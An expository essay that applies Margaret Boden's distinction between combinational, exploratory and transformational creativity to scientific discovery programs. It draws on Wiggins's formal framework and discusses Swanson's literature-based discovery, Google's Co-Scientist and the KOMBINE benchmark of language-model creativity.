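# Boden's three kinds of creativity applied to scientific discovery programs

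## Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden (1936–2025), a British philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, divided creativity into three kinds: combining familiar ideas, exploring an accepted space of ideas, and transforming that space. She believed that the vocabulary of computing could be used to understand the mind, including creativity.

A discovery program is a computer system designed to produce new scientific or mathematical results, or to rediscover old ones. Early examples include BACON, which looked for numerical laws in experimental data, and AM and EURISKO, which added to their own stock of concepts and rules of thumb. Later came robots that run laboratory experiments, and then systems that search over computer programs or use language models to do research. Boden's scheme helps identify what kind of creativity each program showed, and in particular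 whether it changed the rules of its field or only found what those rules already allowed.

### How a new idea is possible at all

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Boden asked how anyone can think a new thought. To create, in the dictionary's sense, is to bring something into being out of nothing, and Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, pointed out that this makes creation seem impossible as well as mysterious. Some people have explained it by divine inspiration and others by intuition. She accepted neither explanation, since psychologists would still have to find out how intuition works.

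Boden's own answer drew on artificial intelligence. A program works by explicit steps, so anyone who describes thinking in computational terms has to say what the steps are. She distinguished four questions: whether computational ideas can help to explain human creativity, whether a computer could appear creative, whether it could appear to recognise creativity, and whether it could really be creative. She answered yes to the first three. She regarded the fourth as philosophical and left it out of most of the book. Sorting discovery programs does not require an answer to it either, so readers who think that no machine could really be creative can still use her scheme.

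### New, surprising and valuable

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden defines a creative idea as one that is "new, surprising, and valuable". She uses "idea" broadly, to include scientific theories, steam engines, jokes and recipes. Creativity comes in degrees, so she would rather ask how creative an idea is, and in which way, than whether it is creative.

An idea can be "new" in two senses. It is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the mind that produced it, however many other people have had it. It is also H-creative (H for historical) if nobody else has had it before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Hardly anyone would call the girl unimaginative, even though Shakespeare had the idea first.

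Boden cared mainly about P-creativity because it is the kind psychologists can hope to explain. Whether an idea is also H-creative depends on what other people have thought, and on which records survived floods, wars and changes of fashion. Historians keep finding that someone had a famous idea earlier, which no theory of the mind could predict. In Boden's terms, a program that works out Boyle's law from old measurements is P-creative but not H-creative.

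Boden treats the distinction between H-creative and P-creative ideas as independent of the distinction between transformational and ordinary ones. For example, a chemist may be the first person to describe a molecule that textbook theory already permitted, and a student may independently reach an idea that overturned a field a century earlier.

"Valuable" is the loosest of the three words. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden says that nobody could count its meanings. This is a serious obstacle for programs in art, because people can seldom state their tastes clearly enough for a machine to apply them. It is less of a problem in science, where biochemists who use evolutionary programs to design drug molecules can often write down the criteria for the program to apply. Scientists still misjudge new ideas,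 though, especially those that break the accepted rules. Boden's example is Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands.

### Conceptual spaces

A conceptual space is a structured style of thought, such as a theory in chemistry, a way of writing fugues, or a national cuisine. People mostly pick one up from their culture or profession. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, says that generative rules define the space by together determining what can be produced in it. Usually nobody has written down all the rules.

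Boden's model for this is English grammar. Any string of words that obeys the syntax is an acceptable sentence, whether or not anyone has ever said it. For her 1994 summary, she made up a sentence about deckchairs on a mountain top some miles away from artificial flowers. Very likely nobody had said it before, but any competent speaker could have, using the same rules as for everyday sentences.

"Could" here refers to what a set of rules can generate, not to odds or anyone's talents. It is used in the same sense when we ask whether 49 could be a square number or whether a certain theorem could be proved by Euclid's methods. Lecture notes from the University of Sussex include the question of how an idea can have been impossible if somebody then had it. It was impossible under the old rules, and the person who had it was able to change them. An idea therefore can't be called impossible in general.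 In a passage from the book quoted in Dartnall (2005), *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds*, Boden insists that "one must identify the generative principles with respect to which it is impossible".

Terry Dartnall, a philosopher who reviewed the book's second edition, still found the notion of a conceptual space unclear. He argued that generative rules work on a stock of basic elements, as grammar works on words, but a potter shaping clay or a person drawing a face does not assemble ready-made elements. So either such work is not the exploration of a conceptual space, or Boden needs another account of what generates the space. This seems a fair criticism of her treatment of the arts. It applies much less to the fields where discovery programs have worked, because equations, molecular formulas and formal proofs do consist of parts put together by rules.

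Conceptual spaces differ enormously in size. People have long since played every possible game of noughts and crosses. Chess has a finite but astronomically large number of possible moves, so players can still find many new ones without changing the rules.

### Combination, exploration, transformation

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar and valuable way. Boden's scientific example is William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump. Both were familiar, and Harvey's contribution was the link. Boden denies that combining ideas is like shaking marbles in a bag, because the link has to make sense. The heart and the pump share a structure (each takes in fluid and drives it onward), and a person needs a good deal of knowledge to notice that, or even to appreciate it once somebody else has. For this reason she judged in 2009 that combination was the easiest kind of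 creativity for people and the hardest for programs. A computer can pair stored items endlessly, but it was difficult to get one to produce valuable pairs.

Exploratory creativity finds new and valuable ideas that the existing rules of a conceptual space already allow. The standard case is routine work within a theory, as when a chemist accepts the current account of molecular structure and works out another compound that it permits. Boden remarks that in some small areas of chemistry, chemists have already identified every possible molecule of the relevant type. She compares exploring to driving in the country with a good map and turning off the motorway into a lane that the driver never knew about, though it was on the map all along.

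Nearly all scientists explore nearly all of the time, so calling exploration "routine" is not an insult. Boden says that Crick and Watson, for example, spent most of their careers exploring conceptual spaces that their few transformative ideas had opened. A scientist who explores a space well also learns its limits, which may give her a reason to change the space.

Transformational creativity changes, drops or adds a defining rule, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Boden's favourite example is the chemist Friedrich Kekulé's work on the structure of benzene. As she tells it, Kekulé had assumed that all organic molecules are built on strings of carbon atoms, but no string gave every atom in benzene the right number of bonds. In 1865, while dozing by the fire, he saw atoms twisting like snakes until one seized its own tail, and he woke with the hunch that benzene might be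 a ring. The old rule had excluded rings entirely. Changing it opened up aromatic chemistry (the study of benzene and its relatives), which chemists spent many years exploring.

To explain the step, Boden supposes that Kekulé already associated snakes with molecules, had the distinction between open and closed curves somewhere in his mind, and habitually asked what happens if an assumption is turned into its opposite. A string is an open curve, and its opposite is a closed one. Closing the curve changes which atoms are neighbours, and an expert chemist knew that this partly determines how a molecule behaves, so the image was worth following up. Boden's account is a reconstruction based on Kekulé's own story of the dream. Dartnall said that he did not know enough history of chemistry to tell whether the example was a good one, but it illustrates the definition even if the history turns out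 to be less tidy.

Boden paired each kind of creativity with a kind of surprise. A combination surprises because it was improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby. An idea found by exploring surprises because nobody had noticed that it fits a familiar style. A transformation astonishes because it had seemed impossible. But in a 1995 reply to critics, quoted in the design paper *Creativity, Surprise and Design*, she granted that exploration can offer surprises "comparable to" those of transformation. An observer's amazement at a program's output therefore does not show which kind of creativity produced it.

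### Ways of changing a space

Boden gives a few general methods for changing a space, even though the space fixes what people can think. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, she describes altering, removing or adding a dimension. She uses "dimension" to mean an organising principle of the space, which this report treats as a defining rule.

The simplest method is to drop a constraint. Under Euclid's fifth axiom, exactly one parallel to a line runs through any point beside it, and a triangle whose angles don't add up to 180 degrees is impossible. Mathematicians who dropped the axiom got non-Euclidean geometry, in which such triangles are ordinary. Arnold Schoenberg similarly dropped the rule that a piece of music must have a home key. He also added new rules, such as using every note of the chromatic scale. Boden thinks this was no accident, because someone who drops every constraint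 has no space left to be creative in.

A thinker can also negate a constraint. In Boden's account, Kekulé kept the idea that carbon atoms form a chain but negated the assumption that the chain has ends.

Boden's 1994 summary includes an almost literal case of adding a dimension, although she introduces it to make a different point. The problem is to prove that if AB equals AC in a triangle ABC, the angles at B and C are equal. The usual proof draws a line from A that cuts the angle there in half, then compares the two smaller triangles. Pappus, a fourth-century mathematician, drew no line and instead compared the triangle with itself the other way round: AB matches AC, AC matches AB, and the angle at A is common to both, so the two triangles are congruent and the angle at B equals the angle at C. To see this, he imagined lifting the triangle up and setting it down again in the trace it had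 left. Plane geometry has no third dimension to lift it into, so Boden says he was cheating, in the sense that every transformation is a cheat.

An early geometry program by Herbert Gelernter produced the same proof, line for line. It stored a triangle as a list of three letters, with no picture of it and no representation of a third dimension. It found the proof by brute-force search, which Boden did not regard as creative. This supports her warning that one has to know how a program worked, as well as what it printed, before crediting it with creativity. But it also means that the written proof lay within the ordinary rules from the start, and that a result someone reached by changing their way of thinking may be reachable without that change.

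The effect of changing a rule depends on how deep the rule is. Boden calls a superficial change a tweak and counts it as exploration, though she admits the boundary is not clear-cut.

### From two kinds to three

Boden began with "two broad types of creativity, improbabilist and impossibilist", as she wrote in the published abstract of her 1994 summary. Improbabilist creativity combined familiar ideas in unusual ways. Impossibilist creativity covered everything people do with conceptual spaces, whether exploring or transforming them.

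The second label never fitted exploration, because an idea found by following the existing rules was possible all along. According to the summary, such an idea is merely novel, and a speaker who comes up with a new sentence has generally done nothing P-creative. Taken strictly, this would mean that most of what working scientists do is not really original.

By 1998 Boden had separated exploration from transformation and listed three main types of creativity, though she noted that these two resemble each other more than either resembles combination. Exploration now counted as a kind of creativity in its own right, and "impossible" described only transformation. The second edition of her book, published in 2004, added a ten-page introduction that set out the three kinds, but Dartnall reports that she hardly changed the main text.

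Boden classed nearly all discovery programs as exploratory. In 1994, she thought that most computer models of creativity could explore a conceptual space but not transform it, because they contained no description of their own rules that they could examine and alter. She added that a few models could transform their space.

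## A formal version: rules of membership, search and value

Boden's generative rules both determine which ideas belong to a conceptual space and serve as the steps by which somebody produces an idea. In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, Geraint Wiggins (2006) separated these two functions. He thought that critics had been too quick to call Boden's scheme vague, and hoped that writing it in set notation would show which of her distinctions were sound.

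### The universe and three sets of rules

He began with a universe, U, the set of all possible ideas, finished or half-finished. Boden never named this set, but transformation makes no sense without it, because a conceptual space can grow only by taking in ideas from outside it. If the space already covered all of U, a thinker could reach every idea by exploring, without transforming the space.

In a small example from chemistry (not one of Wiggins's own), U consists of the ten connected graphs with one to four nodes. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines joining some of them, and it is connected if it is all in one piece. Here each graph represents a carbon skeleton. Each node is a carbon atom, each line is a single bond, and each carbon has enough hydrogen atoms to bring its bonds up to four.

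Wiggins wanted U to hold ideas of every kind, so that ideas could move from one field to another by analogy. Graeme Ritchie tidied up the framework in *A closer look at creativity as search* (2012) and gave each creative system its own smaller universe, such as all possible grids of coloured pixels. The ten skeletons form a universe of this smaller kind.

The membership rules, R, pick out the conceptual space, C, from the universe, U. This is written C = ⟦R⟧(U), where the double brackets turn the rules into a test that gives each idea a score between 0 and 1. An idea belongs to C if it scores at least 0.5. Ritchie explains the sliding scale by pointing out that a text can be more or less recognisable as a story. In the chemistry example, every skeleton scores either 0 or 1. If R contains only the rule that there may be no rings, C has five members, and a chemist who accepts R is roughly where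 Kekulé was before his dream.

The search rules, T, describe how a particular creator searches. At each step they take a list of the ideas found so far and return a new list. Wiggins starts every search from an empty idea, but this example can start from a single carbon atom. Here T contains one move, which adds a carbon atom to the end of a chain. Three steps produce chains of two, three and four atoms, and the search then stops, having reached four of the five members of C. It does not reach the branched skeleton, in which one central atom is bonded to three others, even though R allows it.

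| Carbon skeleton | Compound | Formula | In C (no rings)? | Reached by lengthening a chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One atom | methane | CH₄ | yes | yes |
| Chain of two | ethane | C₂H₆ | yes | yes |
| Chain of three | propane | C₃H₈ | yes | yes |
| Chain of four | butane | C₄H₁₀ | yes | yes |
| One atom holding three others | isobutane | C₄H₁₀ | yes | no |
| Triangle | cyclopropane | C₃H₆ | no | no |
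| Square | cyclobutane | C₄H₈ | no | no |
| Triangle with one atom attached | methylcyclopropane | C₄H₈ | no | no |
| Square with one diagonal | bicyclobutane | C₄H₆ | no | no |
| Four atoms, each bonded to the rest | tetrahedrane | C₄H₄ | no | no |

R is common to a field, while T belongs to an individual. Wiggins compares an expert organist, who can harmonise a chorale melody at sight in the style of Bach, with a student struggling to do it for the first time. Both work under the same rules of harmony, but the organist has much better technique.

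Finally, the value rules, E, separate good ideas from bad ones. Wiggins insists that E must be independent of R and apply to the whole universe. Otherwise nothing outside the space could score well, and nobody would have a reason to change R. His example is Kekulé's ring, which chemists judged by whether it explained the chemical data, a test that did not depend on the molecule's shape. The ring could therefore score well under the old value rules while breaking the old membership rules.

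### Changing the rules

An R-transformation changes the membership rules. A T-transformation changes only the search rules.

Suppose the chemist changes T so that a new carbon atom can attach to any atom already in the molecule. Attaching one to the middle of the three-carbon chain gives the branched skeleton, and her search now covers all of C. R stays the same because it already allowed that skeleton. Wiggins points out that Boden had no explicit counterpart to this case, in which the field permits an idea that a particular creator cannot reach.

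Now suppose she drops the no-ring rule. The other five skeletons enter C, but she still can't find any of them, because adding an atom by a single bond never closes a ring. She also needs a move that draws a new bond between two atoms already in the molecule, and with it her search reaches all ten. Changing R alone may therefore leave a creator with a larger space and no new ideas. This fits Wiggins's method of scoring R and T in pairs, by whether together they lead to something new that is valuable under E.

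A creator can notice that something needs changing when a search fails to find anything valuable. Wiggins calls this uninspiration and lists several kinds. For example, the chemist may want a skeleton in which a carbon atom is bonded to three others. C contains one, but her original T doesn't reach it. This is generative uninspiration, and the usual remedy is a better T.

Suppose instead that she has a compound with the formula C₄H₈ and only single bonds, and she wants to know its structure. Two skeletons in U fit, but both contain a ring, so she can't find either in C, however well she searches. Wiggins calls this conceptual uninspiration, and it is roughly the problem Kekulé had with benzene. She has to change either R or what she wants. If she wants a skeleton with five carbons, U contains none, which Wiggins calls hopeless uninspiration.

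In Boden's account, creators either stay inside their space or change it on purpose. Wiggins noticed that a search can also leave the space unintentionally, because the search rules T may produce ideas that the membership rules R exclude. He called this aberration, deliberately choosing a negative word to reflect the hostility that new styles often meet.

Let the chemist keep the no-ring rule but add to T the move of joining the two ends of a chain. Her search now turns out a triangle and a square, both outside C. Her next step depends on E:

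- If she wants C₄H₈, the square is useful and the triangle is not. Wiggins calls this productive aberration. She should widen R just enough to admit the square, and adjust T so that it stops making triangles.
- If she values any skeleton in which every atom has exactly two carbon neighbours, both are useful. The aberration is perfect, and R should admit them both.
- If she wants an atom with three carbon neighbours, neither is any use. The aberration is pointless, and she should change only T.

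Kekulé's discovery, as he told it, looks at least as much like productive aberration as like a deliberate rewriting of the rules. He saw a ring in a dream, found that it fitted the data, and then dropped the rule it broke.

### Is changing the rules worth more than searching well?

Wiggins doubted Boden's view that transformation is generally a deeper kind of creativity than exploration. An idea that R allows may be extremely hard to find because the space is so convoluted that most people's searches never get near it. Someone who finds it without changing any rules has only explored, yet the find may matter a great deal. Someone else might change R and admit exactly one new idea. The chemist could do this by amending her rule to "no rings except the triangle", which takes C from five members to six. She has changed a defining rule, but it is hard to see why anyone should be more impressed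 by her than by the successful searcher, unless cyclopropane happens to be very important.

Ritchie accepts this consequence and defines a transformation so that a difference of one member is enough. He adds that people who think of transformation as radical may want a stricter definition. Boden in effect already had one, since she would call the triangle exception a tweak and count it as exploration. Her definition excludes the trivial rule change, but a brilliant search still counts only as exploration, so the argument still shows that the kind of creativity behind a result is a poor guide to its value.

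Wiggins did think R-transformation was special. Because a field shares its R, a change to R that people value enough to adopt changes the rules for everyone in the field, whereas a change in T helps only its owner. It therefore matters whose R has changed. Grace and Maher, in *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity*, point out that every member of a field has to learn its rules, so they use R for an individual system's own definition of the space, separate from any definition the society shares. A program also has its own R, usually written by a programmer. If a chemistry program deletes a ban on rings that only its programmer had imposed, it transforms its own space but not the one chemists share, which has included rings since 1865.

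### Transformation as a search among rule sets

Wiggins also argued that transformation is exploration one level up. R and T are texts in some language, so the set of all such texts is itself a universe. As at the lower level, a creator can have membership rules for which rule sets are acceptable, search rules for getting from one rule set to another, and value rules for telling good rule sets from bad.

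In the chemistry example, suppose R may contain either, both or neither of two rules, one forbidding rings and the other forbidding branches (an atom with more than two carbon neighbours), which makes four possible rule sets. C has four members under both rules, five if only rings are forbidden, six if only branches are forbidden, and ten under neither rule. A chemist who moves from one rule set to another transforms her space of molecules. She also explores a space of four rule sets, whose own rules do not change.

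Ritchie pointed out that Wiggins's upper level could be used to grade possible systems as acceptable, valuable or reachable, but that Wiggins never said what makes one system a transformation of another. To fill this gap, Ritchie defines a "revision" as any different system that the upper-level search can reach from the current one. A revision is also a transformation if its membership rules differ from the old ones, so changing only the search rules, T, produces a revision but not a transformation.

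The computer scientist Alan Bundy suggested the two-level view in 1994 and defended it in 2010 in a comment on Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center. In his example, the International Rugby Board keeps amending the rules of rugby to make the game safer or more exciting to watch. Each amendment transforms the game, but the Board can also be described as exploring the possible rules of rugby, guided by its own standards. Bundy concluded that when a program transforms a space by searching among rule sets, a human programmer has almost always done the hard part by constructing the space of rule sets beforehand.

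Boden had answered Wiggins in a short parenthesis in 2009. She wrote that transformation changes some of the initial rules of the space, whereas exploration changes none of them. Her example was genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a program's rules and usually keep the versions that score best. A genetic algorithm is a metarule because it changes other rules but stays the same itself.

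Wiggins and Boden can both be right, because Wiggins describes an activity and Boden describes its effect on a particular space. Searching among rule sets is still searching, but dropping the ban on rings also lets in molecules that were impossible before. However, Boden's reply implies that if the metarules stay fixed, every program that transforms one space is exploring another, so the claim that a program "transformed its space" is incomplete unless it specifies which space.

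Boden accepted only part of Bundy's objection about programmers. In the same National Humanities Center exchange, she agreed that the programmer normally defines both levels, but said this is arguably not so with genetic algorithms, because the space evolves. I think it is more accurate to say that programmers can define an upper space without knowing much about what is in it. A programmer who writes four rule sets knows what each one contains, but one who provides a language in which a program can write rules of any length has hardly foreseen all the rules it could write. Bundy's objection is therefore strong against the first kind of program but much weaker against the second.

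### Must a creator represent its own rules?

Wiggins concluded from the two-level picture that true transformation requires a creator to be "in some sense aware" of the rules it is applying. It has to search among rule sets, so it needs its own rules in a form it can work on. He granted that a lucky accident might also produce a creative result, but classed it separately as "serendipitous" creativity.

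Boden had taken a similar view in 1994, with some support from child psychology. Four-year-olds who can draw a man fluently cannot spontaneously draw a man with one arm, and they find it very difficult even to copy a drawing of a man with two heads. Ten-year-olds can draw such figures by distorting, repeating, omitting or mixing the parts. Boden adopted the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith's explanation that older children have built an explicit description of a skill they could previously only exercise. This is decent evidence that people become more flexible by representing their own rules, but it doesn't show whether there are other ways.

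Boden put evolutionary programs like Karl Sims's 1991 graphics program among the best candidates for transformation by a machine. Sims's program displays twelve images at a time. A person picks one or two, and the program produces the next batch by mutating the code that drew them, sometimes nesting one whole image-drawing program inside another. The new images often look nothing like the ones the person picked. Still, Boden doubted that the program had produced any new styles, because the next mutation could always spoil whatever style it had reached.

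Sims's program stores its rules as code, which another part of the program copies and edits. It makes these changes blindly, with no information about what any rule excludes. If representing its rules in an editable form is enough for awareness, the program meets Wiggins's requirement, and so does EURISKO, which could rewrite its own heuristics (rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success). If awareness means knowing what a rule is for, Sims's program does not meet the requirement, even though it still changes its rules.

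The definitions require an upper-level search to have written rules to operate on, but they don't require the searcher to understand those rules. Aberration requires even less, because the chemist can join two ends without checking the ban on rings, and the resulting square shows that the ban was a mistake. Wiggins wrote that transformation needs aberrant behaviour to trigger it, unless creators are to behave arbitrarily. Grace and Maher describe three ways a domain can be transformed: by learning, by serendipity and by intention.

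Self-representation therefore seems too strong a condition for a space to change. It works better as a test of who deserves credit for the change. If a program happens to produce a ring and its users then rewrite R to admit it, the users transformed the space. The program deserves the credit if it represents R itself, changes it, and continues working under the new version.

### Why the process matters as well as the product

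Nobody could tell from the finished branched skeleton alone whether it came from a search that had always been able to branch, a search whose T had just changed, or a system that had just dropped a ban on branches. Wiggins concedes that such events are probably often indistinguishable from outside.

Gelernter's geometry program is a real example of this. It printed Pappus's proof without having his idea of lifting the triangle. Boden adds that because the program could not look at a figure, it even had to prove that angle XYZ is the same as angle ZYX. Its designers expected it to use the usual proof, which needs an extra line, but its search found Pappus's proof before it had to draw that line.

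Wiggins's terms help to say what differed. Let U be all sequences of geometrical statements, and let R be Euclid's rules of proof. The finished proof was then in C all along. Pappus got there by a new way of looking at the figure, which makes his step a T-transformation. The program changed nothing, because its T was exhaustive enough to reach the proof anyway. Boden does call Pappus's step transformational, but she has in mind a different space, the plane figures in a geometer's head, where no triangle can turn over. At least one mathematician thought there was something improper about it. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, imagined Euclid complaining that the proof had "too much of the Irish Bull about it", according to ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012). (An Irish bull is a remark that contradicts itself.)

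The machine's role is also less certain than Boden supposed. In *From Pappus to today*, a history of the proof, Deakin (2016) writes only that a computer "is said to have" produced it. ThatsMaths reports that Deakin had traced a 1981 *New Yorker* interview in which Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at MIT, said he had produced the proof himself "by hand simulation of what a machine might do". Gelernter's program could still have found it as well. The same short proof could therefore have come from an ancient geometer's mental picture, a computer's exhaustive search, or a person working through a computer's steps by hand.

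The product is still worth examining because, once somebody has written R down, anyone can check whether a result falls inside C. A result inside C follows the field's rules, however strange it looks.

### Four questions for every program

Credit for a discovery can go to the program, its programmers, its users or the field that supplied the rules. Value needs particular care here, because Ritchie distinguishes judging a system's output by the system's own standards from judging it by independent ones, such as human opinion. In Sims's program a person supplies the value rules afresh in every round. The questions to ask are these:

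1. Who set R, the rules for what counts as a possible result?
2. Who set T, the way of searching?
3. Who set E, the standard for a good result?
4. Which of the three did the program itself change?

A program that only lengthens carbon chains follows the rules of membership (R), search (T) and value that its programmer set, and it changes none of them. If it mutates so that it can attach atoms anywhere, it has changed T. If it deletes its own ban on rings, it has changed R, but someone still has to check whether chemists had such a ban.

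## Combination: linking separate literatures and generating research ideas

In 2009, Boden judged combination to be the hardest kind of creativity for computers. Her reason was that people use knowledge built up over a lifetime to pick out interesting pairings, and no program of the time had anything like it.

Boden's example is Macbeth's speech about sleep, which "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care". To find the image apt, a reader has to know that people knit to mend old clothes as well as to make new ones, and that a night's sleep eases worry. Macbeth also calls sleep "great nature's second course", which makes sense only to someone who knows that the second course was the most nourishing part of a meal. A programmer could put exactly those facts into a small program and have it interpret the speech. Boden calls this cheating, because the program would fail on the next poem, though she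 adds that even this would be an achievement.

Programs already did better where a programmer could limit the subject. JAPE, for example, composed punning riddles such as "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar." It combined words from a network of over 30,000 linked entries, but its programmer supplied most of the judgment about which combinations would work. The programmer had to add spellings, sounds and syllable counts to the network, and then write rules for which words would suit each of nine types of joke.

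The claim is therefore that a computer needs both a huge store of knowledge and a way to pick apt combinations from it. Language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, supply much of this knowledge. Picking apt combinations is a separate problem, one that scientists have long faced with the published literature.

### Swanson's A–B–C method

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1986 that libraries contain "undiscovered public knowledge". One group of specialists publishes half of a discovery and another publishes the other half, but neither reads the other's journals. Swanson's method for finding these discoveries became known as literature-based discovery. He reasoned that if one literature links A to B, and another links B to C, then A may be linked to C.

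His best-known case concerned Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Start with the problem, C, which here is Raynaud's disease.
2. Search the papers on C for features, B, that go with it. Papers on Raynaud's disease reported that patients tended to have viscous blood, platelets that clumped easily and vessels that constricted readily.
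3. Search other papers for something, A, that changes B. Papers on dietary fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous, reduced clumping and made vessels less prone to constrict.
4. Check whether anybody has already connected A with C. The two literatures hardly cited each other.
5. Propose the missing link, which is that fish oil may help people with Raynaud's disease.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two sets of papers. Viscous blood might be a by-product of the disease, in which case thinning it would not relieve the symptoms. The effect of a normal dose might be too small to matter. The substance also has to change the blood in the right direction, and one that thickened it would share just as many terms with the Raynaud's papers. Swanson's method therefore produces hypotheses for others to test. In a small controlled trial in 1989, fish oil helped patients with the primary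 form of Raynaud's to tolerate cold, but not those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

Pruning is a problem here too. If a disease has 100 reported features and each leads to 100 substances, there are up to 10,000 chains to consider, and nearly all are worthless. Fish oil stood out because three different features connected it to the disease.

In Wiggins's terms, the membership rules R of this part of medicine already allowed any hypothesis of the form "this substance relieves that disease". Swanson contributed a search rule T, searching for links through B, and good judgement about which links to pursue. As far as anyone knows, the link he found was H-creative, but it did not change the rules about what could count as a treatment.

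### How Google's Co-Scientist works

A language model can look for connections without a fixed chain of three terms. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a system that Google built on its Gemini language model. It consists of several "agents", each of which is the model working under a different set of instructions. A scientist types in a research goal, along with any constraints or first ideas, and a supervisor agent divides up the work:

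- The generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists.
- The reflection agent criticises the drafts. It can search the web, and when the developers gave it that ability, it stopped the system from inventing hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible.
- The ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs. The winner gains Elo points, as in chess, where beating a strong opponent earns more than beating a weak one.
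- The evolution agent rewrites hypotheses to improve them, and a proximity agent measures how closely they are related.
- The meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up. According to Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, the system uses these to adjust the other agents' prompts.

People set most of the rules. By default, a hypothesis must be plausible, novel, testable and safe, and the scientist's goal narrows the field much further. The system applies these value rules itself during the tournament. On the four questions from the previous section, it changes its search rules (T) when it adjusts its agents' prompts, but it does not change R.

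To test whether the extra computation helped, Gottweis and colleagues took the hypotheses for 203 research goals and divided each run into ten equal stages. The average Elo rating rose from the first stage to the last. These ratings come from the system's own tournament, in which the same language model writes and judges the hypotheses, so a blind comparison by outside experts is more persuasive. The experts rated Co-Scientist's hypotheses above those of the other AI systems for both novelty and impact, though the comparison covered only 11 biomedical problems.

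Laboratory tests are even more persuasive. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs, alone and in combination, as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, and some killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory at doses that doctors could plausibly use. These proposals have the same form as Swanson's, with an approved drug in place of fish oil. Experts took part throughout, so they share the credit for the results.

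### The borrowed phage tails

The most debated result concerns how certain stretches of DNA spread between bacterial species. A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, is roughly a protein shell holding DNA, with a tail that attaches to the bacterium. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs, which spread by exploiting phages. These islands make their own shells but not tails. Since a tail usually fits only certain bacteria, it was puzzling that the same islands appeared in different species.

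A group at Imperial College London had found the answer by experiment but had not yet published it when they put the question to Co-Scientist. According to Gottweis and colleagues, the system proposed that the islands widen their host range by interacting with the tails of diverse phages, which matched the unpublished finding. The proposal was at most P-creative, since the researchers had already found the answer.

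Shahhosseini and colleagues argue that the mechanism was absent from public data, so the system could not have retrieved it. They conclude that the result went beyond recombination and may be an early sign of transformational creativity.

The complete answer was unpublished, but a large part of it was already in print. In 2023 the Imperial group published a paper on this family of islands, with a title that described them as stealing phage tails to spread. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the system had received this paper as input. When the researchers wrote it, they believed that an island could take tails only from phages in the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. José Penadés, one of the group's leaders, told the magazine that all the pieces were already in print and that the system had put them together.

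The conclusion would not follow even if the premise were true. Swanson was the first to publish the link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, and that link is a clear example of combination. An idea that nobody has published is new, but any of the three kinds of creativity can produce new ideas.

The proposal still has some value. The system picked a few useful pieces out of a large literature, which is close to what Boden said would be so difficult for computers. But the researchers helped by giving it a well-posed question that they knew had an answer, whereas Swanson had to find his own question.

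### Measuring combination with KOMBINE

A handful of successes says little about how often a language model finds an apt combination. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, built a benchmark called KOMBINE to measure it. The current version covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers took 283 well-known people, things and ideas from Wikidata, a public database, and paired items from different domains. Each model then did three tasks:

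- **Association** means linking the two items by a chain of true statements. One model got from radio to the Milky Way by way of the song "Vincent", Vincent van Gogh and *The Starry Night*.
- **Analogy** means finding the same relations on both sides and using them to invent something. A whale's skin hosts barnacles, much as a mattress cover hosts dust mites. A vacuum cleaner removes the mites, so one model invented a "whale groomer drone" to remove the barnacles.
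- **Blending** means naming an abstract pattern that both items fit, then describing a new thing that draws on both. From Adam Smith and bacteria, one model took the pattern of independent agents whose local signals produce order without central control, and invented a "market colony".

An answer is valid if it meets the conditions of its task. For an association, every statement in the chain must be true. Valid answers also earn points for surprise and originality. An answer is surprising if it connects ideas with distant meanings, and original if it differs from the other answers to the same item. The distances come from a text-embedding model, which represents phrases as points in space.

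On average, the models produced valid associations 59.0% of the time, valid analogies 53.4% and valid blends 43.4%. Blends usually failed at the first step, which is finding a pattern that fits both items. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate matrix whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which fits bread but not photosynthesis. When a model found a pattern that fit both items, it described a coherent blend 97.1% of the time. Schapiro and colleagues call this difficulty in finding a shared pattern an "abstraction bottleneck".

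The ten-point gap between analogies and blends is an average, and some of the best models reverse it. GPT-5.6 Sol got 70.0% of its analogies and 83.3% of its blends right, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 got 86.7% of its analogies and 56.7% of its blends right. The 35 models produced 2,070 inventions over the two tasks, or about 30 per model on each, so a single answer moves a model's score by more than three points. The individual rankings are therefore somewhat uncertain, and the results don't show that difficulty with blends is a fixed limit of language models.

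Different models also tended to invent the same things. Asked to blend opera with documentary film, one came up with a "testimony opera" and another with a "docu-opera", both using archive footage, sung testimony and melodies based on speech. Schapiro and colleagues counted an invention as a repeat if at least two of its properties closely matched those of another model's invention for the same pair. By that measure, 19.9% of all inventions were repeats, including 37.3% of blends and 2.6% of analogies. Models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to match as models from different companies. A scientist who asks one model for a new combination may therefore get much the same idea as a rival who asks another.

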